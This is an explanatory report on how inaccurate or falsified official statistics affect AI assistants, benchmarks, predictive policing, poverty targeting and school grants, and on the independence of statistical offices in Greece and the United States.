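*StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, and told it to use the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. When they asked ten times in one conversation, the answers were correct 34 per cent of the time. When they asked in ten separate conversations, the rate was 17 per cent. When they loaded the publication into ChatGPT and asked five more times, it was 14 per cent. These rates presumably count individual figures, since ten whole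 tables could not be 34 per cent correct. The test involved only 25 prompts, but G7 growth rates are among the most widely published statistics in the world.

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) reports a harder test. In June 2025 its authors, two data scientists, asked roughly ten tools for the UK's GDP growth in each quarter of 1973. The table shows some of the answers, in per cent.

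| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official series (ONS) | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Llama without web access, first attempt | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama without web access, second attempt | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

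Few of the tools were right, and none was right repeatedly. The authors expected the tools to change quickly and saw answers change from day to day, so the table is a poor guide to how any product performs now. It is more useful for showing the different ways an answer can be wrong.

Llama, which had no web access and answered from memory, gave a different answer on each of four attempts, all of them believable. ChatGPT's answer differed from the official series only in the first two quarters, which ONS had revised at some point between 2018 and 2025. Two ONS pages also gave different figures for what seemed to be the same measure. ChatGPT may therefore have repeated an outdated official figure, although the paper does not establish this.

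A user can catch a guess like Llama's by asking again, because the answer changes. But an assistant that looks up a falsified official figure would give the same answer each time, so asking again would not reveal the falsification and would make the answer look more reliable.

The IMF's remedy, a system also called StatGPT, uses the language model only to translate a question into a precise request to an official database, which returns the published figure. Tebrake and colleagues say that this retrieves the exact figure "every time". The IMF built the system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the design removes the step at which a model might invent a figure. The model could still request the wrong series, such as quarterly growth instead of annual growth. Tebrake and colleagues therefore ask statistical offices to describe their data more fully, so that each request has only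 one meaning.

In a July 2026 review of other researchers' work, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns that a statistic can lose its reference period or a footnote about a revision on its way from the statistical office to the user. The review cites a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

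That result is worrying because some falsified statistics, such as Argentina's price figures, stay online with a warning attached. An assistant that dropped the warning would present them as ordinary data. The study tested how ChatGPT judged articles, though, and an assistant connected to a statistical database might do better if the warning were attached to each number.

The OECD also cites a test in which a system that retrieved passages from government policies was 90.7 per cent accurate on well-structured text and 85.6 per cent accurate on a less structured collection. The test covered policy documents, so it is weak evidence of how accurately assistants repeat statistics, but it supports the advice that statistical offices should publish data in a form that programs can read easily.

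The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* proposes a check on every number an assistant gives. Each figure the assistant receives comes with an identifier and a rule, for example that the number must match exactly or may be rounded. When the assistant writes a number, it must attach the identifier. A separate program then compares the number with the original, and the user sees a tick if the two agree under the rule or a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier gets no mark, and users should treat it as unverified.

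The comparison does not depend on the language model, so it is more reliable than instructing the model to copy carefully. It is also better than a citation, since an assistant can cite the right page and still misquote it. If the official growth rate is 2.74 per cent and the rule allows rounding to one decimal place, an answer of 2.7 would get a tick and 2.9 would get a warning.

But the tick means only that the number matches the dataset. When Argentina reported a poverty rate of 4.7 per cent for the first half of 2013, an assistant that repeated it would have received a tick, while one that gave a more realistic university estimate would not have, unless someone had added the university's data to the system. The World Bank describes the protocol as a way to keep AI-generated numbers faithful to official data, so this is a limit of its purpose and not a fault in its design. Users may still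 take a tick to mean that the number is true. To help prevent this, whoever runs the system could link the identifier to a warning or a rival estimate and require the assistant to show it alongside the number.

### Official figures as the answer key

Official figures also affect which models look accurate. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and some answer keys come from official statistics. *BRoverbs* (2025), a paper about Portuguese proverbs, describes WorldBench (Moayeri and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests models on facts about individual countries and checks their answers against World Bank data. Models made more errors about poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa.

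The World Bank compiles many of its indicators from figures that national authorities supply, so a benchmark based on those indicators can treat a false figure as the correct answer. If a country's true unemployment rate is 12 per cent but its government reports 8, the benchmark would mark 12 as wrong. Training a model to improve its score would then teach it to give the government's number.

This also complicates the finding about poorer countries. Models probably make more mistakes about them mainly because less has been written about them online. But their statistical offices often have less money and older surveys, so the answer key may be less accurate too. The benchmark cannot show whether a large error is due to the model, the key, or both.

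Honest sources also disagree. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark about Nigeria with an extension to 54 countries, takes its answers from official statistics, World Bank indicators and a programme of household health surveys. It found that the World Bank's figures for the fertility rate, the average number of children per woman, differed from those in the survey programme's national reports, and it dealt with such conflicts by choosing a single source for each indicator. This makes the scores consistent, but a model that has learned the other source's figure will lose marks.

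Part of the problem is how the questions are worded. The government's figure of 8 per cent correctly answers "What unemployment rate did the government report?" but not "What was the unemployment rate?" Naming the source in every benchmark question would at least avoid presenting official claims as facts about the world.

Testers would learn more by marking answers against a second set of figures. For Argentine inflation between 2007 and 2011, they could compare each answer with both the official index and Cavallo's much higher one, based on online prices. Answers close to the official rate would suggest that the model had learned the false series, and answers close to the online rate would suggest that the independent estimates had more influence. Developers could run this test on existing models without any training, but only for countries where someone outside the government had produced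 independent figures.

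## Systems in use: policing, poverty targeting and public funding

Governments use state data in software and formulas to decide where to send police patrols, who receives emergency cash and how much money a school district gets. Police officers have deliberately falsified some of the records that patrol software might use. The known faults in the data used for cash payments and school grants are bias and ordinary error, which can still send money to the wrong people.

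### Crime records in New York and Los Angeles

Police departments compile the crime figures by which the public judges them. New York's department gave these figures more weight in 1994 when it introduced CompStat, a management system under which precinct commanders answer for their crime figures at regular meetings. The most important figures cover serious crimes such as robbery, burglary and felony assault, and an officer can lower them by recording a lesser offence.

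*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) draws on 1,770 replies to an email survey of retired New York police officers. Officers described burglaries recorded as trespass, thefts recorded as lost property, and a robbery split into a minor theft and a minor assault. Among those who retired between 1981 and 1993, 30.3 per cent knew personally of reports that colleagues had changed to make the numbers look better. The share rose to 34.5 per cent among those who retired between 1994 and 2001, and to 55.5 per cent among those who retired between 2002 and 2012.

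The survey does not show how many reports officers changed. Everyone who retired after CompStat began was asked to describe only the years from 1994, so the latest retirees had more years to draw on than those who left in the 1990s. That may explain part of the jump to 55.5 per cent, but not why the latest group also exceeded the earliest one, whose members could draw on whole careers.

Eterno and colleagues also cite hospital records as an outside check. Emergency room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. But the records show only 224 visits for firearm assaults in 1999, when New York had more than 600 murders. Hospitals were probably missing many cases then, so better record-keeping may explain part of the later rise.

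The police commissioner appointed former federal prosecutors to review the department's audits of its crime figures. According to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013), the reviewers estimated that the department should have reported 619 more felony assaults in 2009, when it reported about 16,000, and 782 more in 2010. They also cited substantiated misconduct in the 81st Precinct, where supervisors had allegedly pressed officers to downgrade crimes. The table shows how their estimates changed the trends from 2009 to 2010.

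| Crime | Reported change, 2009 to 2010 (%) | Re-estimated change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8 | +5.4 |
| Felony assault | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Burglary | −4.3 | −4.0 |
| Grand larceny | −3.6 | −2.9 |

Every trend looked slightly worse after the correction, but none changed direction. According to Morganteen (2013), the reviewers concluded that misclassification "may have an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates". Their estimates include honest mistakes as well as deliberate downgrading.

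The gap between recorded and actual serious assaults was larger in Los Angeles, and there was less evidence that it was intentional. A Los Angeles Times investigation in 2014 found widespread errors in how police classified serious assaults, and the newspaper followed it with *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015). *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined a sample of 3,856 reports of lesser crimes and estimated that correct classification would have raised the number of aggravated assaults by about 36 per cent a year between 2008 and 2014.

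That estimate counts errors in only one direction. A police audit found that about 6 per cent of the aggravated assaults reported in 2014 should have been classified as simple assaults. If both rates applied to the same year, the true number of aggravated assaults would have been about 130 for every 100 reported. The inspector general blamed faulty procedures, misunderstandings across the department and unclear FBI guidance, for instance on how to classify choking. He attributed only a few cases to individual officers.

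Correcting the fault made the data harder to compare across years. The department trained its staff and began to classify assaults more accurately from late 2014, so at least some of the rise in 2015 came from better recording. Software that compared 2015 with 2013 would have counted that part of the rise as an increase in violence.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) found that police had misclassified 3.1 per cent of the assault-related reports it sampled. The audit compared each report's code with the officer's written account but did not check whether the account was true. Retired New York officers described colleagues changing the wording of reports, which this kind of audit would miss.

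### The dispute over Washington's figures

In August 2025 President Trump ordered a federal takeover of Washington's police department and accused the city of publishing fake crime numbers. The city had already suspended a district commander over allegations that he had altered his district's statistics. The argument that followed mixed up the separate questions of whether officers had altered records and whether crime had really fallen.

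According to the Washington Times (2026), a 554-page internal police report found that senior officials had reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences. One captain downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", an offence that the public daily crime report leaves out. He admitted the labels were wrong and blamed extreme pressure at crime briefings. The suspended commander reclassified 157 offences and said he did it for accuracy.

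The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2025) blamed the police chief, Pamela Smith, for pressing commanders to make the changes. The internal report did not accuse her of ordering them, although several officials said she frightened subordinates into telling her what she wanted to hear. She denied compromising her integrity and resigned in December 2025. According to Newsday, federal prosecutors reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and charged nobody. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026) reported that the department put 13 officers on leave in May 2026 and that two of them had left by late July.

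Crime had very probably fallen, though the falsification seems to have exaggerated the decline. The House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff argued that crime had fallen in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* adds that police officers and close observers generally agree, and that homicides, which are hard to hide, have dropped every year since 2023.

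Nobody has established how accurate the Metropolitan Police Department's published crime figures are. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) examined the department's safeguards between 2015 and 2025, not the accuracy of the figures. Around 2013, the department had closed a unit, independent of patrol officers, that checked whether each report's classification matched the facts in it. The records system also lacked basic controls over who could change data, and officers said that others could reclassify their submitted reports without their knowledge.

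Official counts can also differ without manipulation. For 2025, Washington's public system shows 126 homicides and the FBI's shows 116, and the inspector general considers both correct under their own rules. In the first months of 2026, recorded killings in the city fell by 36 per cent, while recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon rose by 37 per cent. Assaults may have become more common, or officers may have stopped downgrading them, as happened in Los Angeles.

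### Software that learns from police records

Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely to happen or who is likely to be involved. PredPol, an American product that many police departments bought, used the type, place, date and time of each past crime. If an officer records a burglary as trespass, a program that forecasts burglaries has one fewer burglary in its data. Downgrading crimes in this way therefore tends to draw patrols away from the districts that do it, and leaves residents with less protection.

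*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while government investigations or court settlements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to the prediction system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. Chicago provided the strongest evidence that a system had used such records.

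The overlap shows a risk but does not measure any harm. Richardson and colleagues did not compare the systems' predictions with what accurate records would have produced, and police departments disclosed too little for anyone to do so. The researchers' term "dirty data" also covers problems that push predictions in different directions, including downgraded crimes, planted evidence and racially biased stops. For example, planted drugs add crimes to a neighbourhood's record, while downgraded burglaries remove them.

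New York comes closest to a case of falsified figures being used in a prediction system. In 2015, two years after the prosecutors' review, its police department hired Azavea to forecast crime from the department's historical records. Richardson and colleagues found no explanation from the department or Azavea of how they would deal with the unreliable records. Los Angeles was already working with PredPol when the misrecorded assaults came to light, but no evidence shows whether the software used them.

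### When patrols produce the next year's data

Even honest records can skew such software's predictions, because police find more crime where they look for it. In 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, according to estimates based on a national health survey. When simulated patrols found extra crimes in those neighbourhoods and the researchers added these to the data, the predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary by HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, describes this as amplifying biases already present in policing.

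PredPol's defenders pointed out that it excluded drug offences and used crime reports instead of arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were crime reports too. The exclusion of drug offences is a better objection, because residents report most burglaries, while the police usually find drug crimes by looking for them. The simulation therefore shows how the mechanism works but does not reproduce what PredPol's customers saw.

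PredPol's founders tested the software in Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the patrol areas. This suggests that the software did not worsen racial disparities in arrests compared with the analysts, but both relied on the department's records, so the comparison could not reveal bias in those records. The Markup (2021) later obtained millions of PredPol's predictions and found that they were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents.

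In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled predictive policing mathematically with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

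Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in neighbourhood A and 11 per cent of the time in neighbourhood B. The officer should spend slightly more time in B. But in Ensign and colleagues' model, each crime found in B makes another visit there more likely, and they prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so falsified records would affect it. With 100 balls of each colour, the officer will on average spend half the time in each area. If A's commander had downgraded half of A's crimes before the software arrived, the urn would start with 50 red balls and 100 black. A would then on average get only a third of the patrols in the long run, even if the commander reported honestly from then on.

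Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in the other area, and crimes that residents report count as much as crimes that officers find, their formula gives A 46 per cent of the patrols, close to the correct 48. If A's officers then downgraded half of the residents' reports, removing them from the data, A's share would fall to 30 per cent. Ensign and colleagues propose adjusting the data for how often officers visit each area, which solves the feedback problem but would not restore the missing reports.

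The simple urn model assumes that patrols never deter crime. It also never discounts old crimes, whereas PredPol gave recent crimes more weight. A system that discounts old records would recover from a past falsification sooner than the urn model does.

Most of this research is about products that no longer exist. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, took over some of its staff and technology. Since February 2025 the EU has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not cover place-based systems. The British government announced in 2025 that it wanted a crime-prediction map covering England and Wales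 by 2030. As of 2026, forecasting where crime will happen is still lawful in most countries and still depends on what officers record.

### Finding poor households in Togo

Togo used AI to distribute cash aid. Its government had no register of poor households when the Covid-19 pandemic began, so it launched Novissi, a cash programme that people joined by mobile phone. The government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers including Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock to extend the programme to rural areas.

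The researchers used a map of wealth estimated from satellite images to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, which are small districts. They then interviewed about 9,000 phone users to estimate how much each one consumed, and trained a model to predict that amount from phone records, such as patterns of calls and texts. The programme paid people in the chosen cantons whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. The approach added more than 50,000 recipients.

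A phone call is too short to record everything a family consumes, so interviewers asked about things associated with poverty. The weight given to each answer came from official data, a national household survey of 2018 and 2019. If that survey had understated rural poverty, the labels would have too.

The team published the programme's errors in the journal *Nature* in 2022. The phone model wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the geographic methods that the government was considering, but 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a complete register would have. People without a phone or a voter card could not sign up for the programme.

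Those were prediction errors, and the gaps in coverage were a bias against people without the right documents. There is no public sign that anyone falsified the Togolese surveys. But the researchers also used survey answers to calculate the error rates, so falsified answers would have made the programme look more accurate than it was.

### The surveys that check the figures

The satellite map came from a model trained on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that the United States had funded since 1984 and that covered about 90 countries. A typical survey visits thousands of homes and records facts such as what the floor is made of, whether there is a toilet, and which children have been vaccinated. Because the map is built on those answers, it does not need a government's official poverty rate.

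These surveys were only partly an outside check, because the national statistical office often did the interviewing. But an American contractor helped to design the sample, trained the staff and checked the results. The questionnaire was nearly the same everywhere, and researchers could download each household's anonymised answers. To hide poverty, a government would have had to invent consistent data on floors, toilets and children's heights for thousands of households.

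Such surveys can uncover errors in official vaccination figures. From 2000 an international fund, GAVI, paid poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. In 2008 Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the official reports with household surveys, including the DHS. The reports implied that 13.9 million additional children had been vaccinated, but the surveys implied only 7.4 million. Some of the gap was probably due to poor record-keeping, since clinics often did not know how many children lived nearby, but over-reporting also brought countries more money.

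The US government ended the programme in February 2025 as it dismantled its aid agency, leaving surveys unfinished in many countries. The Gates Foundation later provided interim money to complete some of them. UNICEF runs a similar series, and the World Bank supports surveys of household spending, so the check remains in some places.

Existing poverty maps still work because their developers can keep training models on old survey answers. The harm from losing new surveys will grow with time. A model trained on a 2019 survey would link each kind of landscape to the wealth people had then, and without new interviews, developers would not know if a drought or a war had changed that link. If a government's own survey were the only recent one, developers would have to use it both to train the model and to check its estimates.

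### Ordinary error and school funding

US school funding shows how much money can shift even when nobody falsifies data. Under Title I, the federal government gives extra money to school districts with many poor children. The Census Bureau uses a household survey, tax returns and food-aid records to estimate how many there are in each district. A formula written into law then turns those estimates into grants as mechanically as any model would, though it does not learn from data.

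In a 2022 article in *Science*, Ryan Steed and colleagues measured how errors in the Census Bureau's poverty estimates affect grants to school districts. They repeatedly simulated the poverty counts the Bureau might have produced, given the known size of its errors, and recalculated the grants each time. On average, about $1.06 billion of the $11.7 billion in grants for 2021, or roughly 9%, went to the wrong districts.

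Random errors average out over the whole country but not for a single district. Total funding is fixed, so giving one district too much leaves less for the others. Thresholds make the effect of errors worse. One type of grant goes only to districts where more than 15 per cent of children are poor, or where there are more than 6,500 poor children. A district with 310 poor children out of 2,000 qualifies, at 15.5 per cent. If the estimate of poor children is 5 per cent too low, the rate comes out at 14.7 per cent and the district loses the whole grant.

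Steed and colleagues also tested the effect of adding statistical noise, small random changes that stop anyone from identifying individuals in published data. This practice became the subject of a US government order in 2026. Adding enough noise for fairly strong protection moved about another $50 million, less than a twentieth of what the existing errors moved. The errors hurt some minority groups more than others. Basing grants on an average of several years instead of a single year reduced the problem.

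Averaging works because the errors are mostly random, and it would not correct for an authority that overstated its count every year. School districts have a reason to overstate, but the Census Bureau makes the estimates and gains nothing when one district gets more money. Police departments, by contrast, write the records that others use to judge them.

### Has falsified data caused an AI failure?

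No public record appears to trace the failure of a government AI system to deliberately falsified statistics. The best-known failures had other causes. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for debts between 2015 and 2019 because it assumed that each person had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. The debts could therefore be wrong even when the tax office's yearly income figures were correct.

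A closer case is Henan, where officials reportedly turned people's health codes red in 2022 by putting false data into an automated system. But the data were records about particular people, not statistics, and the system produced the result the officials wanted.

Proving such a case would require evidence that officials falsified a series, evidence that the system used it, and a comparison with the decisions that true figures would have produced. New York's reviewers found evidence of falsification. For evidence of use, Richardson and colleagues had to rely on what police departments and their suppliers chose to publish, and in four of the 13 places they could not tell whether tainted records had been available to the software. Nobody has made the comparison for a police system. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that no such failure has happened.

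## The record of independence rules for statistical offices

Satellite data, tax receipts and prosecutors can expose a false figure after a government has published it. Rules on professional independence are meant to prevent false figures by denying politicians the power to order them. Most governments have formally accepted such rules, but the better evidence of whether they work is what happened when a chief statistician or an agency came under pressure.

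### What the rules require

The most widely applicable independence rules are the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, ten short principles that the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under them, statistical offices should choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", publish impartially and use people's answers only for statistics. The offices may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. The principles do not cover who appoints or dismisses a chief statistician.

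The first version of the European Statistics Code of Practice, from 2005, gave the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility for deciding on statistical methods, standards and procedures" and for the content and timing of releases, according to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association. A 2011 revision added that governments must appoint heads only for their professional competence, and that the law must list the grounds for dismissing them. An EU regulation now makes much of this binding.

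In the United States, a 2018 law requires federal statistical agencies to be accurate and objective, and a 2024 regulation, the Trust Regulation, sets out how. The regulation gives agencies authority over their methods and release schedules and bars the Commerce Department from editing statistical releases except in a few narrow cases, according to the economist Justin Wolfers's newsletter, Platypus Economics. It does not limit the president's power to dismiss an agency's head. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has a four-year term, but the president can dismiss the commissioner at any time. The president must give Congress reasons 60 days before removing the director of the Census Bureau.

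| | UN principles | European Code | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the head | No rule | Professional competence only | President nominates and Senate confirms (BLS and Census Bureau) |
| Dismissal | No rule | Only on grounds listed in law | President may dismiss |
| Methods | Professional considerations | Head decides alone | Agency decides |
| Release dates | Impartial release, no fixed dates | Announced in advance | Announced in advance |
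| Penalty for political pressure | None | None | None |

The last row is the weakest part of all three. An American statistician who leaks a person's confidential answers can go to prison for up to five years, but an official who presses that statistician to change a method faces no comparable penalty. The EU can fine a state for misreporting its deficit, but the fine is for the false figure, not for any pressure that produced it. Statisticians from other countries review how well each European office follows the Code, and the main consequence of a bad review is embarrassment for the government.

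### Greece: fifteen years in court

Andreas Georgiou had spent his career at the IMF before he took over the Greek statistical office in 2010. The office, newly renamed ELSTAT, had lost credibility over the deficit figures. That November he sent Eurostat corrected deficit figures for 2006 to 2009, including a 2009 deficit of 15.4 per cent of GDP, and Eurostat accepted them. In September 2011 Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into him.

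The most serious accusation against Georgiou was complicity against the state, for allegedly inflating the deficit. Greek courts repeatedly cleared him of it, but according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021), investigators had opened another case on the same accusation in 2016, this time also implicating Eurostat officials.

A court also found against him in 2017 for "simple slander" over his defence of the corrected figures. Simple slander in Greek law covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. In May 2023 the Greek Supreme Court annulled the ruling that had upheld this judgment, Amstat News (2023) reported.

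Of the charges against him, Georgiou was convicted of violation of duty, because he had not put the corrected figures to a vote of ELSTAT's board before sending them to Eurostat. Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case* reports that the court gave him a suspended two-year sentence in 2017. His lawyer told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Courthouse News, that it was like facing trial over a fatal car crash and being convicted of driving with an expired licence. The same day, a European Commission spokeswoman expressed "full confidence" in ELSTAT's data from 2010 onwards.

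The conviction depended on how the court interpreted the European Code. Georgiou argued that its "sole responsibility" clause left the decision to him and not to the board. The heads of the statistical offices of Austria, Finland, France, Ireland and Italy, among others, supported his reading, but the court rejected it. He then asked the Greek Supreme Court to seek an interpretation from the EU's Court of Justice. The Supreme Court did not do so, and it confirmed the conviction in 2018.

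In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had violated Andreas Georgiou's right to a fair trial. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), an opinion piece sympathetic to him, stresses that the Greek court had in effect refused to refer the question about the Code. The Greek government challenged the European court's ruling in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge a month later. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) welcomed the Greek Supreme Court's decision to reopen the case, and the Supreme Court held a hearing in September 2025.

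On 14 September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled Georgiou's conviction. The Greek news site bankingnews.gr, in *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026), described the decision as an acquittal that ended his prosecution.

The dispute over the vote mattered because, with a vote, a majority of ELSTAT's board could have kept the 2009 deficit at the 13.6 per cent Greece reported in April 2010 instead of revising it to 15.4, whatever the accounts showed. But a board can also restrain a chief statistician who is dishonest or follows a minister's orders. The Code gives the decision to one person, so it protects the figures only if the government appoints someone honest and cannot easily replace them.

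The corrected deficit figure stood throughout the court cases because Eurostat had accepted it and no Greek court could change what Eurostat published. Georgiou had much less protection. The Code gave him a defence that Greek judges were free to reject, and he spent 15 years contesting the charges at his own expense. Chief statisticians elsewhere in Europe have reason to consider his experience before making an unwelcome correction.

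### The United States: dismissing the commissioner

On 1 August 2025 BLS reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the social media posts in which he gave his reasons. He wrote that McEntarfer, whom his predecessor had appointed, had faked job numbers before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. He cited two overstatements, of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs, and said the latest figures were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad.

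The two overstatements happened, but they are poor evidence that BLS was trying to help Harris. BLS surveys employers every month, revises its estimates as late replies arrive, and once a year checks them against tax records that cover nearly all jobs. It announced the 818,000 correction in August 2024 and the 112,000 one on 1 November, four days before the election. An agency trying to help her would have had good reason to withhold both. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, said that the numbers are complete before a commissioner sees them.

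The dismissal was legal, because neither the Trust Regulation nor the law on the commissioner's term required the president to show misconduct. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republican senators objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015, by 51 votes to 47. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that BLS would announce any change in advance, with the research behind it.

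Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data. BLS, with a long-serving deputy as acting head, reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. It published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing just hours before Matsumoto's confirmation. Senate resistance also helped by keeping out the more contentious nominee. But staff habits and a few senators' objections are not rules, and a later president might meet less resistance.

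The rules also do little to protect budgets and staffing. More than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026. The agency had reduced the sample of prices behind the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 indexes in its producer price report. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, which left the first such gap in the agency's history. A government can therefore weaken a statistic without telling anyone what the figure should be. The administration also plans to strip an estimated 50,000 federal employees of job protections. Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017 and one of Bloom's co-authors, fears that this will extend to the statistical agencies.

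### Putting a price on trust

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy. They used the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which counts newspaper articles containing terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. The index rose from an average of 251.2 in the week before the dismissal to 378.0 in the week that began with it.

Other events raised uncertainty that week, so the researchers reduced the figure in two steps. Uncertainty tends to rise slightly after large revisions to job numbers. Using jobs reports since 1985, they estimated that the revisions of 1 August accounted for 8.4 points and subtracted them. Then they searched Google News for that week's articles mentioning uncertainty. Of the 253 articles, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, so they attributed 18.6 per cent of the remaining rise to the dismissal. For an upper bound, they compared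 only articles about McEntarfer with articles about Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve who announced her resignation on the same day.

| | Baseline | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index, after allowing for job revisions | 118.4 points | 118.4 points |
| Share attributed to the dismissal | 18.6% | 70.4% |
| Rise attributed to the dismissal | 22.0 points | 83.4 points |
| Implied loss of GDP | $19 billion | $73 billion |
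| Loss per dollar of the BLS budget ($704 million) | $27 | $104 |

To turn points into dollars, they borrowed a 2016 estimate, by Bloom and two other economists, that a 90-point rise lasting a month cuts industrial production by 1.1 per cent. The baseline calculation is:

(22.0 / 90) × 1.1% × $31.1 trillion × (12 / 52) ≈ $19 billion

The last fraction converts a month of uncertainty into a week. Bloom and colleagues round the result to $20 billion, or a benefit of about $25 for every $1 spent on BLS.

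The direction of the effect is plausible, but its estimated size depends on several generous assumptions. The formula applies a fall in industrial production to the whole of GDP, although service output usually fluctuates less than factory output. It also uses a full year's GDP, which implies that output stays down for a year after one bad week. Bloom and colleagues defend this by arguing that doubts about the data will last and that some firms will abandon research or training plans instead of postponing them, but they offer no evidence that either happened.

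The 18.6 per cent share is also uncertain, because the number of articles on a subject is only a rough guide to how much worry it caused. The day before the dismissal, Trump signed new tariff rates for dozens of countries. If tariffs caused more uncertainty per article than the dismissal did, the baseline is too high.

The "$25 for every $1" figure is also easy to misread. The researchers divided $20 billion, the estimated cost of losing some trust for a short time, by the agency's whole budget. An extra dollar for BLS would not produce $25 of benefits, and McEntarfer's dismissal had nothing to do with the budget. Bloom and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the public did not lose all its trust and because BLS data have many other uses. Those are reasonable arguments for the agency's overall value, but they do not make the estimate of this one effect more certain.

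### Orders from the Commerce Department

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, belong to the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the department restricted how they may protect people's privacy. A table showing that a county has exactly one widower over 90 could reveal his other answers to anyone who knows him. The Census Bureau had often dealt with this by adding noise, so that the table might show two such widowers, or none. Under the new order, the bureau can only make the table coarser, for example by rounding or combining counties, or leave the entry out.

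The department said it aimed to give the public "accurate and objective information", according to Brookings' *What's the noise*. Coarser tables are also easier to understand than tables with deliberate errors. The order exempts some research projects and synthetic datasets.

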